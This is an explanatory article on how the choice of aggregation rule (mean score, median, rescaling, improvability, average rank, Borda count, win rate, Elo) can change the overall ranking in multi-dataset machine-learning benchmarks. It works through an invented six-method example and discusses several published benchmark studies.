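# How the choice of aggregation rule can reverse the conclusions of a multi-dataset machine-learning benchmark

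## What a benchmark over many datasets has to summarise

In a machine-learning benchmark, researchers run several methods on the same data, measure how well each one performs, and publish the results so that others can choose a method or compare a new one with the existing ones. A method here is anything the benchmark compares, such as a learning algorithm, a trained language model, or a procedure for turning text into numbers. If there is only one dataset, the scores rank the methods from best to worst. A benchmark with thirty datasets produces thirty rankings, which usually differ, so somebody has to decide how to merge them.

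An aggregation rule merges the results from many datasets into one overall ranking, called the consensus ranking. *A benchmark of categorical encoders for binary classification* (Matteucci, Arzamasov and Böhm, 2023) applied ten rules to the same set of results and found that two rules can return different consensus rankings.

### The score table and the positions in it

A benchmark over many datasets produces a table of scores, with one row per method and one column per dataset. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) represents the scores of *n* methods on *m* datasets as an *n* × *m* matrix of numbers between 0 and 1, where higher is better. It defines an aggregation rule as a function that takes such a matrix and returns an ordering of the *n* methods. The matrix is the only input, so a dataset's size or importance does not affect the ordering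 unless someone builds weights into the function.

Some of the choices that shape a ranking are made before aggregation starts. Each cell in the table is already a summary. In the encoder benchmark, it is an average over five train-and-test splits of a dataset, with the learning algorithm, performance measure and tuning procedure held fixed. Changing any of these produces a different table. Cells can also be empty because a method crashed or failed to converge. *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options* (Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues, 2021) reports that many authors do not say how they handled these gaps.

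The table below gives the accuracy (the percentage of correct predictions) of six methods on five datasets, with no missing scores. The numbers are invented and serve as the worked example throughout.

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 80 | 74 | 67 | 81 |
| B | 88 | 78 | 73 | 70 | 85 |
| C | 89 | 79 | 95 | 50 | 60 |
| D | 87 | 77 | 94 | 66 | 82 |
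| E | 86 | 76 | 72 | 69 | 84 |
| F | 85 | 75 | 71 | 68 | 83 |

To rank the methods within a dataset, sort its column and give the best score position 1, the next best position 2, and so on. (For an error measure, where lower is better, the sorting runs the other way.) That yields a second table, of ranks:

| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
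| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| E | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| F | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

No two methods tie here, but if they did, each would receive the average of the positions they share. For example, if B had matched C's 89 on dataset 1, the two would have shared positions 2 and 3 and received 2.5 each. The positions in every column would still add up to 21. Other conventions treat ties differently. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2019) explains that in competitions on biomedical image analysis, tied entrants all receive the best of the shared positions, so two methods with the same top score both win.

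### Measuring how far two rankings agree

The same three measures serve for comparing the rankings from two datasets and for comparing the consensus rankings from two rules.

The Kendall distance is the number of pairs of methods that two rankings put in opposite order. Six methods make 15 pairs. Datasets 1 and 3 oppose each other on three of them (A and C, A and D, B and D), while datasets 1 and 5 oppose each other on ten. Most papers rescale this count into a coefficient called Kendall's tau, which *STRABLE* (2026), a benchmark of 108 tables that contain text as well as numbers, writes as

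$$\tau = 1 - 2 \cdot \frac{\text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. A tau of 0.5 means that a quarter of the pairs are in opposite order. *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks* (Zhang and Hardt, 2024) instead uses τ for the share of pairs in opposite order, so a value of 0 in that paper means perfect agreement.

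Spearman correlation also runs from −1 to 1, but it depends on how far each method moves. Take the difference *d* between a method's two positions, square it, and add up the squares over all *n* methods. Without ties, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

Between datasets 1 and 5, A and C each move four places, E and F three, B two and D none. The squares of these moves sum to 54, which gives a correlation of −0.54. Because the moves are squared, one long move lowers the correlation more than several short ones that add up to the same distance.

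Both of these measures cover the whole ranking, but many readers care only about the top. For this reason, Matteucci and colleagues report the Jaccard index of the sets of best methods alongside Spearman correlation. The index is the number of methods in both sets divided by the number in at least one. If one ranking has A alone in first place and another has A and C tied for first, the index is 1/2.

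| Datasets compared | Kendall distance (of 15) | Kendall's tau | Spearman correlation | Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 1 and 5 | 10 | −0.33 | −0.54 | 0 |
| 4 and 5 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1 |

Datasets 1 and 3 (second row) have different winners, even though their full rankings agree fairly well.

### Why the best method changes from dataset to dataset

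An appendix to *STRABLE* gives a compact way to think about this. It splits the score of method *i* on dataset *d* into three parts:

$$X_{i,d} = \mu_i + \beta_i^{\top} z_d + \epsilon_{i,d}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the method's mean performance over all datasets of the kind in question, $z_d$ is a list of the dataset's properties, $\beta_i$ describes how strongly each property affects the method's performance, and $\epsilon_{i,d}$ is noise. Subtracting the same expression for a second method *j* shows that *j* can beat *i* on a dataset despite a lower mean, either because the dataset's properties suit *j* better or because of noise. A property that helps or hurts every method equally, such as one that makes the dataset harder for all of them, cancels out in the subtraction and doesn't change their order.

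Adding datasets helps with only part of this. In the model, the variance of the average gap between two methods shrinks in proportion to 1/*N* for *N* datasets, so the order of the means becomes clear eventually. The individual datasets go on differing as much as before. (The model also takes the order of the means as the true ranking, which is already a choice in favour of averaging scores.)

Some dataset properties have a very large effect on how methods rank. *STRABLE* ranked its methods separately on the third of its tables with the fewest words per cell and the third with the most. The tau between the two rankings was about 0.09, meaning that about 45% of pairs of methods were in opposite order, close to the 50% expected from unrelated rankings. Rankings from two random halves of the benchmark have a tau of about 0.86. Those halves are somewhat larger samples than the thirds, but sampling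 noise can't account for most of the difference. Subject matter had much less effect. Of eight application fields, only food, with six tables, had a ranking further from the overall one than expected for a random sample of that size.

*OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) examined the same issue on a much larger collection of 1,815 datasets. It compared three families: boosted decision trees, which add up many small trees, each correcting its predecessors; neural networks trained afresh on each dataset; and TabPFN, a network that its developers trained in advance on millions of synthetic tables. No family came close to winning on every dataset. The boosted trees won on 31.6% of them, the neural networks on 33.9% and TabPFN on 34.5%. The neural networks tended to win on larger datasets with more categorical columns, the trees on datasets with skewed features, and TabPFN on small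 datasets (2,773 rows on average, against 8,260 for the neural networks). These win rates probably understate TabPFN's performance a little, because the comparison used each family's best score on each dataset, and the other two families had several members to choose from.

Noise alone can produce a ranking. Wiesenfarth and colleagues simulated two competitions among five algorithms on 50 test cases and got the same final ranking in both. In the first, the algorithms' score ranges did not overlap. In the second, all the scores came from a single distribution, so no algorithm was really better than another.

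Rankings of language models can also differ between benchmarks because the models saw different things in training. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks and found an average tau of only 0.52 between benchmarks. Even the two mathematics benchmarks, with their similar subject matter, had a tau of only 0.55. When every model was first fine-tuned on each benchmark's own training data, to make their preparation equal, the average rose to 0.76. The share of model pairs that two benchmarks ranked in opposite orders fell from about 24% to about 12%. Much of the original disagreement therefore reflected uneven preparation, though this experiment measures what a model can reach after adaptation rather than how well it works out of the box.

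### Why authors still want one ranking

Most benchmark studies go beyond the score table and aggregate the results across datasets into an overall evaluation, as Nießl and colleagues observe. They also note that there seems to be no consensus on how to turn results from several datasets into a ranking.

People want an overall result from many datasets for several reasons. Practitioners often have to choose a method for data it hasn't been tested on, so Painsky (2026), in *Who is the Winning Algorithm?*, argues that the quantity of interest is the probability that a method wins on a future dataset. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers of language models can't practically release a separate model for every use, and so want to know which general-purpose model is best. Researchers also have trouble measuring a field's progress when each benchmark gives a different ranking, and Zhang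 and Hardt give this as their reason for combining many tasks into one benchmark.

The results do not clearly define which algorithm is "best overall". Painsky gives the example of algorithm A, which comes first on one dataset and second on four others, and algorithm B, which comes first on two of the datasets and third on the other three. B has more wins, but A has the better mean position, at 1.8 against 2.2.

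For some uses, there is also a case against producing any overall ranking. *Beyond IID* (2026), a benchmark of 27 methods on 142 tabular datasets, warns that the global ranking may not match the ranking within any one kind of data. In its results, pretrained tabular models lead on average but lose to neural networks on large or grouped data. *Position* (2026) likewise argues that state-of-the-art claims become less informative as a benchmark's tasks become more varied. These objections seem right for readers who know what their data look like and can consult the results for that kind of data. They are weaker for someone who must choose one method before seeing the data.

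### Rules that use scores and rules that use positions

Aggregation rules are either cardinal, using the scores themselves, or ordinal, using only the methods' ranks within each dataset. Zhang and Hardt's example of a cardinal benchmark is BIG-bench, a large collection of language-model tasks that ranks models by average accuracy. Their ordinal example is HELM, a test suite that ranks models by how often each beats the others. They also compare datasets to voters and methods to candidates, and several ordinal rules come from voting theory.

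If C drops from 95 to 76 and D from 94 to 75 on dataset 3 of the worked example, C is still first, D second and A third with 74. The table of ranks stays the same, so every ordinal rule must return the same consensus ranking as before, but a cardinal rule may return a different one.

Whether that is a strength depends on whether the 20-point gap between D and A on dataset 3 means anything. The table of ranks counts it as one place, the same as the one-point gap between C and D, so an ordinal rule loses the difference in size. A cardinal rule keeps it, but needs scores that are comparable between datasets, and often they aren't. Painsky gives the example of two datasets with typical errors of about 0.1 and about 100, where the first would hardly affect an average. *Quo Vadis, Visual In-Context Learning?* (2026), a benchmark of computer-vision models, combines ranks because its tasks use measures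 with different units and ranges.

That benchmark also mixes the two approaches. It averages scores over the datasets within each task, ranks the models on those averages, and then averages the ranks over tasks. Under Gordienko and colleagues' definition, the whole procedure is cardinal, because a change in scores can alter the result even when the order of the models within every dataset stays the same.

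On the worked example, four common rules will put four different methods first.

### What counts as a reversal

Changing the aggregation rule can reverse a benchmark's conclusions in at least three ways. The top-ranked method can change. Two methods anywhere in the ranking can swap order, with X above Y under one rule and below it under another. Or the set of recommended methods can change, which matters when a study recommends several methods as roughly equally good.

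Two rankings can agree closely overall and still have different winners. If A and C are exchanged in the ranking on dataset 1 (A, C, B, D, E, F), the winner changes, but the Kendall distance is only 1 out of 15 and the Spearman correlation is 0.94, which most people would call near-perfect agreement. A recommendation of the top two methods would also stay the same. If A instead stays first and the other five are reversed, the winner is unchanged, but 10 of the 15 pairs are in opposite order and the Spearman correlation drops to −0.14.

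So anyone who claims that results "reverse" needs to specify which of these happened and what varied. Nießl and colleagues used 288 combinations of choices to re-analyse a comparison of 13 methods for predicting patient survival, and eight of the 13 came first in at least one. But the combinations varied the selection of datasets, the performance measure and the treatment of missing values as well as the aggregation rule, so the count does not isolate the effect of the rule.

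## Ranking by average score

The simplest aggregation rule takes the mean of each method's row in the score table. If $s_{i,d}$ is the score of method *i* on dataset *d* and there are *m* datasets, the mean score is

$$\bar{s}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{d=1}^{m} s_{i,d}$$

and the method with the highest mean comes first. Gordienko and colleagues describe this rule as the default in many prominent test suites, including GLUE, SuperGLUE and MMLU, which all test language models. It used to be rare. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, surveyed the papers at a large machine-learning conference from 1999 to 2003 and found that in no year did more than 10% of the relevant ones average over datasets.

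In the worked example, D has the highest mean accuracy (81.2), followed by B (78.8), A (78.4), E (77.4), F (76.4) and C (74.6). D isn't the best method on any dataset, but it ranks first because of dataset 3, where it scores at least 20 points more than every method except C. Without that dataset, D would drop to fourth with a mean of 78.0, behind B (80.25), A (79.5) and E (78.75).

### What the mean assumes

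Averaging gives a point on one dataset the same weight as a point on any other. This would be right if, for example, the five datasets represented equally large groups of cases and all wrong predictions were equally serious. D would then make the fewest mistakes and would be the method to use. Demšar accepts that averaging can make sense for closely related problems, such as records of one disease from several institutions. He doubts that scores on unrelated problems are comparable, and he considers their average meaningless if they aren't.

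Even when every score is a percentage, some datasets influence the average more than others. *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) points out that scores have a maximum, so tasks on which methods still have room to improve implicitly get more weight. In the worked example, the methods differ by 5 points on dataset 1 but by 24 on dataset 3.

Room to improve also makes the mean easier to game. Gordienko and colleagues prove that to bring a method to the top, a developer must raise its total score by *m* times the gap between its mean and the leader's, where *m* is the number of datasets. The developer can do this with the fewest datasets by training first on those with the largest possible gains. F's mean is 4.8 points below D's, so F needs 24 more points in total. It could gain all 24 on dataset 3, where its score could rise by up to 71. If perfect accuracy were attainable, any of the other five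 methods could overtake D by improving on a single dataset.

### When the datasets use different scales

The problem gets much worse when the datasets use different performance measures. *What are the best systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three methods and six tasks, where lower scores are better. Its methods A, B and C are not the ones in the worked example. Each method's position on a task is in brackets.

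| Task | Method A | Method B | Method C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 0.3 (3) | 0.1 (2) | 0.0 (1) |
| Task 2 | 5 (3) | 4 (2) | 3 (1) |
| Task 3 | 10 (1) | 13 (2) | 15 (3) |
| Task 4 | 0.02 (2) | 0.01 (1) | 0.03 (3) |
| Task 5 | 1.0 (1) | 2.2 (3) | 2.0 (2) |
| Task 6 | 0.4 (3) | 0.3 (2) | 0.2 (1) |
| Sum of scores | 16.72 | 19.61 | 20.23 |
| Sum of ranks | 13 | 12 | 11 |

The mean gives the order A, B, C. The sum of ranks, which orders methods as average rank does, gives the reverse order, C, B, A. Task 3 causes the reversal, because A beats C by 5 units there, more than C's combined margin on the three tasks where it beats A. Without task 3, the sums of scores are 6.72, 6.61 and 5.23, and the mean also gives C, B, A.

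Colombo and colleagues use the example to argue for ranks, but it doesn't fully justify them. If we rescale the scores on each task so that the best method gets 0 and the worst gets 1, the means are 0.58 for A, 0.49 for B and 0.47 for C, the same order as with ranks. So the inversion comes from the units of measurement, and rescaling is enough to remove it. Colombo and colleagues object that rescaling fails to capture how hard each task is, and that some measures have no upper or lower limit. The second objection doesn't apply to rescaling between the best and worst observed scores, which always exist.

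They also tested the effect of scale in a simulation with 20 methods, 20 tasks and 20 test cases per task. Method *n* had random scores centred on φ*n*, so the true order was known, and a larger φ made the methods easier to tell apart. They multiplied the scores on one task by a constant and measured the error as the share of method pairs ranked in the wrong order. For smaller φ, doubling the scores on that task was enough to push the error of ranking by the mean above 90%, while larger φ required a factor of 7. The error of the rank-based rules did not change, because multiplying a task's scores by a positive number does not change their ranks.

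These figures are hard to reconcile with the description. An error above 90% means that the ranking is almost reversed. If the inflated task followed the true order like the other 19, the ranking would still tend to agree with the truth even if that task alone decided it. The figures do make sense if the inflated task followed the reverse order, as the corrupted tasks did in the paper's preceding experiment, where their scores were centred on −*n*. The ranking by mean score then reverses once the factor exceeds about 19φ, which is about 2 for φ = 0.1 and 7 for φ = 0.37. On that reading, the simulation shows that one bad task can outweigh 19 good ones if its scale is large enough. This is narrower than the paper's claim that rescaling any one task can produce an arbitrarily large error.

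### Extreme scores, the median and other means

A single extreme score can dominate a mean even when all the datasets use the same units. Demšar notes that an excellent result on one dataset can make up for poor results on others, and that one total failure can outweigh fair results on most of the rest. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) tests learning agents on Atari video games. When it averaged scores relative to a baseline, the agent LSH appeared far better than the other four, entirely because of one game, Zaxxon.

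The median score, $\operatorname{med}_d\, s_{i,d}$, is the middle value of a method's row and is much less sensitive to such results. LSH's large lead disappeared when the median replaced the mean. In the worked example D still comes first, with 82, but C rises from last place to third because its scores of 50 and 60 no longer count:

D 82, A 80, C 79, B 78, E 76, F 75.

A less obvious weakness of the median is that it compares scores from different datasets. D's median of 82 comes from dataset 5, where D ranks fourth, while A's median of 80 comes from dataset 2, where A ranks first. If dataset 2 were easier and every method scored 10 points more on it, every mean would rise by 2 points and the order of the means would stay the same, but C would have the highest median, with 89 against D's 87. The median is therefore less sensitive than the mean to outliers but more sensitive to differences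 in difficulty. It can also produce ties. *How not to Lie with a Benchmark* (2021), a re-analysis of language-processing leaderboards, left it out because benchmarks often have only about ten tasks, so competing methods can have the same median.

That paper instead considers two other kinds of mean:

$$\text{geometric} = \Big(\prod_{d=1}^{m} s_{i,d}\Big)^{1/m} \qquad \text{harmonic} = \frac{m}{\sum_{d=1}^{m} 1/s_{i,d}}$$

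The geometric mean solves the problem of units when all scores are positive. Multiplying one dataset's scores by 10 multiplies every method's geometric mean by the same factor, so the order doesn't change. But using it means averaging the logarithms of the scores, a transformation Demšar considers of questionable use. A single zero also makes the whole mean zero. In the example from Colombo and colleagues, C's 0.0 on task 1 would give it a geometric mean of 0, the best possible result, however badly it did on the other tasks.

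The harmonic mean gives low scores even more influence. In the worked example, both means give the same order as the ordinary mean, but *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) found a serious effect in SWE-fficiency, a benchmark on which AI agents try to make software run faster. SWE-fficiency takes the harmonic mean of 498 task scores, and severe slowdowns get very low scores. A task with a score of 1 adds 1 to the denominator, while a task with a score of 0.00134 adds about 746. One such task made up 33.6% of the denominator for Claude Opus 4.5, and across the submissions the worst ten tasks made up between 58.5% and 82.8%. A ranking in which 2% of the tasks have most of the weight is a poor measure of typical performance, even if a severe slowdown may well deserve a penalty.

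### Rescaling each dataset

The usual remedy for unequal scales is to rescale each dataset before averaging, so that the best method gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

$$\tilde{s}_{i,d} = \frac{s_{i,d} - \min_j s_{j,d}}{\max_j s_{j,d} - \min_j s_{j,d}}$$

*TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science agents, rescales scores within each competition and budget, after reversing the sign of measures where lower is better. In the worked example, rescaling puts A first with 0.763, ahead of D (0.688), B (0.657), C (0.520), E (0.470) and F (0.364).

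The winner changes because rescaling divides each dataset's scores by their range. Rescaling also subtracts the minimum, but that shifts every method equally and so can't affect the order. Ranking by the average rescaled score is therefore the same as ranking by a weighted mean of the original scores, with each dataset weighted by 1 divided by its range. The ranges are 5, 5, 24, 20 and 25 points, so a point on dataset 1 now counts five times as much as a point on dataset 5. A's 3-point leads over D on datasets 1 and 2 are worth 0.6 each, and their total of 1.2 is more than the 0.83 that D gains from its 20-point lead on dataset 3.

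Rescaling replaces the assumption about how much a point matters with the assumption that the gap between the best and worst methods matters equally on every dataset. This is a reasonable guess when the units have nothing in common, but a poor one when all the methods perform almost identically on some dataset, because rescaling then stretches differences that may be pure noise over the whole range from 0 to 1.

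The weights also depend on which methods are in the comparison. C, which came fourth, is the worst method on datasets 4 and 5 by a wide margin. If we remove it, the ranges there shrink from 20 and 25 points to 4 each, and B takes first place with 0.657 while A falls to 0.476. With the plain mean, removing a method that isn't first can't change the winner.

One way around this is to fix the ends of the scale in advance. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains that the second version of its Open LLM Leaderboard sets random guessing to 0 and a perfect score to 100 on each benchmark, which acts as a change of weights. In its example, model A scores 0 on a test that requires written answers and 52 on a two-option multiple-choice test, while model B scores 10 and 40. A leads on the raw means, 26 to 25. But 52 is barely better than guessing,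 and after rescaling B leads by about 5 to almost 0. This reversal occurs if B's 40, which is below chance, counts as 0. If the rescaling formula is applied without that floor, 40 becomes −20 and A stays ahead.

Other benchmarks use different reference points. *ScoringBench* (2026), which compares pretrained models for tabular data, subtracts each dataset's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so the weights depend on the spread of all the methods, not only on the two extremes. This would also put A first on the worked example (0.57), with B (0.27) just ahead of D (0.25). *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a continuously updated benchmark for tabular data, includes a score that sets the best method to 1 and the median method to 0, and raises anything negative to 0. On the worked example (taking the median as the midpoint between the third and fourth scores), this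 puts B first with 0.48. C comes second with 0.44, because its very low scores on datasets 4 and 5 are raised to 0, the same as a median score, and D drops to fifth with 0.19.

### Improvability

TabArena also introduced a measure called improvability, which expresses how far a method is from the best one as a percentage of its own error:

$$\text{improvability}_i = \frac{100\%}{m}\sum_{d=1}^{m} \frac{e_{i,d} - \min_j e_{j,d}}{e_{i,d}}$$

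Here $e_{i,d}$ is the error of method *i* on dataset *d*, and lower values are better. Each term is a ratio, so the units cancel, and an error gives the same percentage whether it is measured in metres or millimetres. This allows TabArena to combine classification and regression datasets.

Taking 100 minus accuracy as the error in the worked example, D comes first again:

| Method | Mean score | Median score | Rescaled, worst to best | Improvability |
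|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78.4 | 80 | **0.763** | 22.2% |
| B | 78.8 | 78 | 0.657 | 21.4% |
| C | 74.6 | 79 | 0.520 | 23.3% |
| D | **81.2** | **82** | 0.688 | **16.2%** |
| E | 77.4 | 76 | 0.470 | 27.4% |
| F | 76.4 | 75 | 0.364 | 30.8% |

This rule treats equal percentage cuts in error as equally valuable, so going from 2% to 1% is as good as going from 40% to 20%. A point therefore counts for more where errors are low. On dataset 3, D's error is 6% and C's is 5%, so the one-point gap is 17% of D's error. On dataset 4, D's error is 34% and B's is 30%, so the four-point gap is only 12% of D's error. This seems a sensible way to count for a system that is already close to perfect. But if the best method makes no errors, every method that makes any gets 100%, whether it is wrong in 0.1% of cases or 40%.

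### The case for using scores

The main argument for using scores despite these problems is that the size of a difference often matters to the person choosing. For this reason, *TabICLv2* (Qu, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a pretrained model for tabular data, reports improvability as its main measure.

Rajabinasab, Nejad and Zimek (2026), in *MARS*, call the weakness of ranks "magnitude-blindness" and construct several scenarios to show it. In one, method A beats B by 0.81 to 0.80 on 30 datasets but scores 0.10 against B's 0.95 on the other ten. A third method, C, is worse than both on all 40 datasets. A has the better average rank (1.25 against 1.75), but B has the much better mean score (0.84 against 0.63). Few people would choose A unless they knew their own data resembled the first 30 datasets.

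Their proposed rule combines the two kinds of information by multiplying each rank by a weight and averaging the results. The weight is the range of scores on the dataset divided by the method's lead over the worst method. In another scenario, A beats B by 0.95 to 0.50 on half the datasets and loses by 0.94 to 0.95 on the rest, with C at 0.30 throughout. The average ranks of A and B tie at 1.5, but their weighted ranks are about 1.5 and 3.75 (lower is better). The weights depend on the worst method, as in ordinary rescaling, so adding or removing a weak competitor can change them.

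The scenarios are invented, and they all assume that a gap of a given size means the same thing on every dataset. Rajabinasab and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold, and that this is the main reason people use ranks. Some benchmarks reduce this problem by keeping the scores but limiting how much any one of them can affect the result. *fev-bench* (2025), a forecasting benchmark, clips extreme values before computing its score-based measure and reports the result next to the average share of competitors that each method beats.

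## Ranking by average rank

A method's average rank is the mean of its positions on the individual datasets. If $r_{i,d}$ is the position of method *i* on dataset *d*, its average rank over *m* datasets is

$$\bar{r}_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{d=1}^{m} r_{i,d}$$

The method with the lowest average rank comes first. In the worked example, this is B (2.4), followed by A (2.8), C (3.4), D and E (3.8 each), and F (4.8).

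D has the highest mean score but drops to a tie for fourth place when methods are ranked by average rank. This is because its 20-point lead over A on dataset 3 counts for less than A's 3-point leads on datasets 1 and 2, which are worth three places each. B's scores are mostly unremarkable, but it finishes ahead of D on every dataset except dataset 3.

Average rank is well regarded in machine learning largely because Demšar (2006) recommended the Friedman test, which uses only ranks, for comparing several methods over several datasets. *Should we really use post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (Benavoli, Corani and Mangili, 2015) lists the test's advantages: measures on different datasets needn't be comparable, scores needn't be normally distributed, and a few extreme results have little effect. Average rank is also common in forecasting, where benchmarks such as GIFT-Eval use it.

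### The Friedman and Nemenyi tests

Noise alone can produce a ranking, so the Friedman test checks whether the average ranks differ by more than chance would explain. It starts by assuming that the *n* methods are equally good, so every ordering of them is equally likely on every dataset, and then proceeds in four steps.

1. Add up each method's positions to get its rank sum $R_i$. In the worked example the sums are 14 for A, 12 for B, 17 for C, 19 for D, 19 for E and 24 for F.
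2. Work out the sum that each method would have on average if they were all equally good, which is $m(n+1)/2$, or 17.5 here.
3. Square each method's distance from that value, add up the squares and rescale the total:

$$S = \frac{12}{m\,n(n+1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(R_i - \frac{m(n+1)}{2}\Big)^2$$

4. Compare *S* with the chi-squared distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which describes roughly how large *S* gets by chance.

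In the example the squares add up to 89.5, so *S* is about 5.1. With six methods it would have to exceed 11.07 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Equally good methods would produce differences at least this large about 40% of the time. (The chi-squared approximation is rough with only five datasets, but 5.1 is so far below the threshold that this doesn't matter.)

If the Friedman test does find a difference, a post-hoc test then looks for the pairs of methods responsible. Under the Nemenyi test, two methods differ significantly if their average ranks are at least one critical difference (CD) apart:

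$$CD = q_{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{n(n+1)}{6m}}$$

The square root is the standard deviation of the difference between two methods' average ranks when every ordering is equally likely. On one dataset, each method's rank has variance $(n^2-1)/12$, and the ranks of two methods have covariance $-(n+1)/12$, because when one method takes a good rank, the ranks left for the other are worse on average. The variance of the difference is therefore $n(n+1)/6$, and averaging over *m* datasets divides it by *m*. The factor $q_\alpha$ depends on the significance level and grows with the number of methods, because comparing more pairs creates more chances of a false positive. At the 5% level it is 1.96 for two methods and 2.85 for six.

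The critical difference in the example is 2.85 × √(42/30) = 3.37. The largest gap in average rank, between B and F, is only 2.4, so the data can't separate even the first method from the last. If the average ranks stayed the same, it would take 10 datasets to separate B from F, and 356 to separate B from A. Papers often show such results in a critical-difference diagram, which places the methods along a line by average rank and draws a bar joining those too close to separate.

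*fev-bench* criticises the Nemenyi test for often being too conservative and for giving only a yes or no for each pair of models. The forecasting benchmark instead resamples its 100 tasks 1,000 times and computes, for each pair, the range in which one model's share of wins over the other usually falls. If the whole range lies above 50%, the lead doesn't depend much on which tasks happened to be in the benchmark. By this standard, the top model, Chronos-2, is clearly ahead of the others, but either TiRex or TimesFM-2.5 could be second.

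### Borda count, mean win rate and Elo

Several other well-known rules return the same ranking as average rank. The Borda count, a voting rule from the eighteenth century, gives a method *n* − 1 points for first place on a dataset, *n* − 2 for second, and so on down to 0 for last. A method in position *r* therefore gets *n* − *r* points, and over *m* datasets it collects

$$\text{Borda}_i = m\,(n - \bar{r}_i)$$

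Mean win rate is the share of its competitors that a method beats on a dataset, averaged over the datasets. A method in position *r* has *n* − *r* methods behind it, out of *n* − 1 competitors, so its mean win rate is

$$W_i = \frac{n - \bar{r}_i}{n-1}$$

Both quantities depend on the scores only through the average rank, and both rise when it falls, so they put the methods in the same order. This still holds with ties, as long as tied methods share the average of their positions and each gets half a win. If a leaderboard counts only outright wins, methods that frequently tie get lower win rates, and the order by win rate can differ from the order by average rank.

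Elo ratings look less like a version of average rank. They come from chess, and benchmarks usually compute them with the Bradley-Terry model, which assigns each method a strength $\theta_i$ and assumes that the chance of *i* beating *j* depends only on the difference in strength:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(\theta_i - \theta_j)/400}}$$

The ratings are the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most likely. Only the differences between ratings matter, so one rating has to be fixed, often at 1000.

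*fev-bench* proves that these ratings also give the same order when every method runs on every task. At the best fit, each method's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Suppose that *i* has a higher rating than *k*. Then the model gives *i* a better chance than *k* against each of the other methods, and a more than even chance against *k* itself. The predicted win total of *i* is therefore higher than that of *k*. Since predicted and actual totals are equal, *i* also has the higher mean win rate. If the two ratings are equal, the win rates are equal by the same argument.

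The table gives all four measures for the worked example, with D's Elo rating fixed at 1000.

| Method | Average rank | Borda points | Mean win rate | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 2.4 | 18 | 0.72 | 1182 |
| A | 2.8 | 16 | 0.64 | 1127 |
| C | 3.4 | 13 | 0.52 | 1050 |
| D | 3.8 | 11 | 0.44 | 1000 |
| E | 3.8 | 11 | 0.44 | 1000 |
| F | 4.8 | 6 | 0.24 | 864 |

When every model has a score on every dataset, Elo ratings depend only on each model's total wins, not on which models it beat. B's rating implies a 58% chance of beating A, although B beats A on only two of the five datasets.

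The equivalence fails when the table has gaps, because Elo adjusts for the strength of the opponents a method was compared with and a plain win rate doesn't. This adjustment is useful on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two language models and there is no full table. *fev-bench* fills in any gaps. A model that crashes on a task gets the score of a simple baseline, and a model whose training data overlapped with a task gets the score of Chronos-Bolt, an older model without that overlap.

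A leaderboard with columns for average rank, win rate and Elo may therefore be showing one rule three times, and a model that comes first in all three has not passed three separate tests. Different leaderboards can also use nearly the same rule under different names. Gordienko and colleagues note in their study of benchmark rigging that MTEB, a benchmark for models that turn text into numbers, uses the Borda count. HELM originally used mean win rate, which differs from the Borda count only in how it treats ties.

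*fev-bench* reports win rates alongside the skill score, which, unlike win rate, measures how much a model reduces a baseline's error. Chronos-2 ranks first on both. For point forecasts, though, TiRex is second by win rate (77.0% against 76.1% for TimesFM-2.5), while TimesFM-2.5 is second by skill score (30.2% against 30.0% for TiRex).

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

E and F finish behind B on every dataset in the worked example, so no one would choose either over B. But if we remove them and rank the remaining four methods again, B loses first place.

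| Method | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Dataset 5 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | **2.0** |
| B | 3 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2.6 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3.0 |

With both E and F removed, A wins with an average rank of 2.0 against B's 2.4, though no score of A or B has changed. Removing only one of them leaves A and B tied at 2.4.

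The reversal happens because a method's rank on a dataset depends on how many other methods finish ahead of it. When B beats A, the gap between their ranks is one plus the number of methods that finish between them. On datasets 4 and 5, where B beats A, E and F finish between them, which adds two places to B's advantage on each dataset, or four places in total. On datasets 1 to 3, where A beats B, E and F finish behind both and add nothing to A's advantage.

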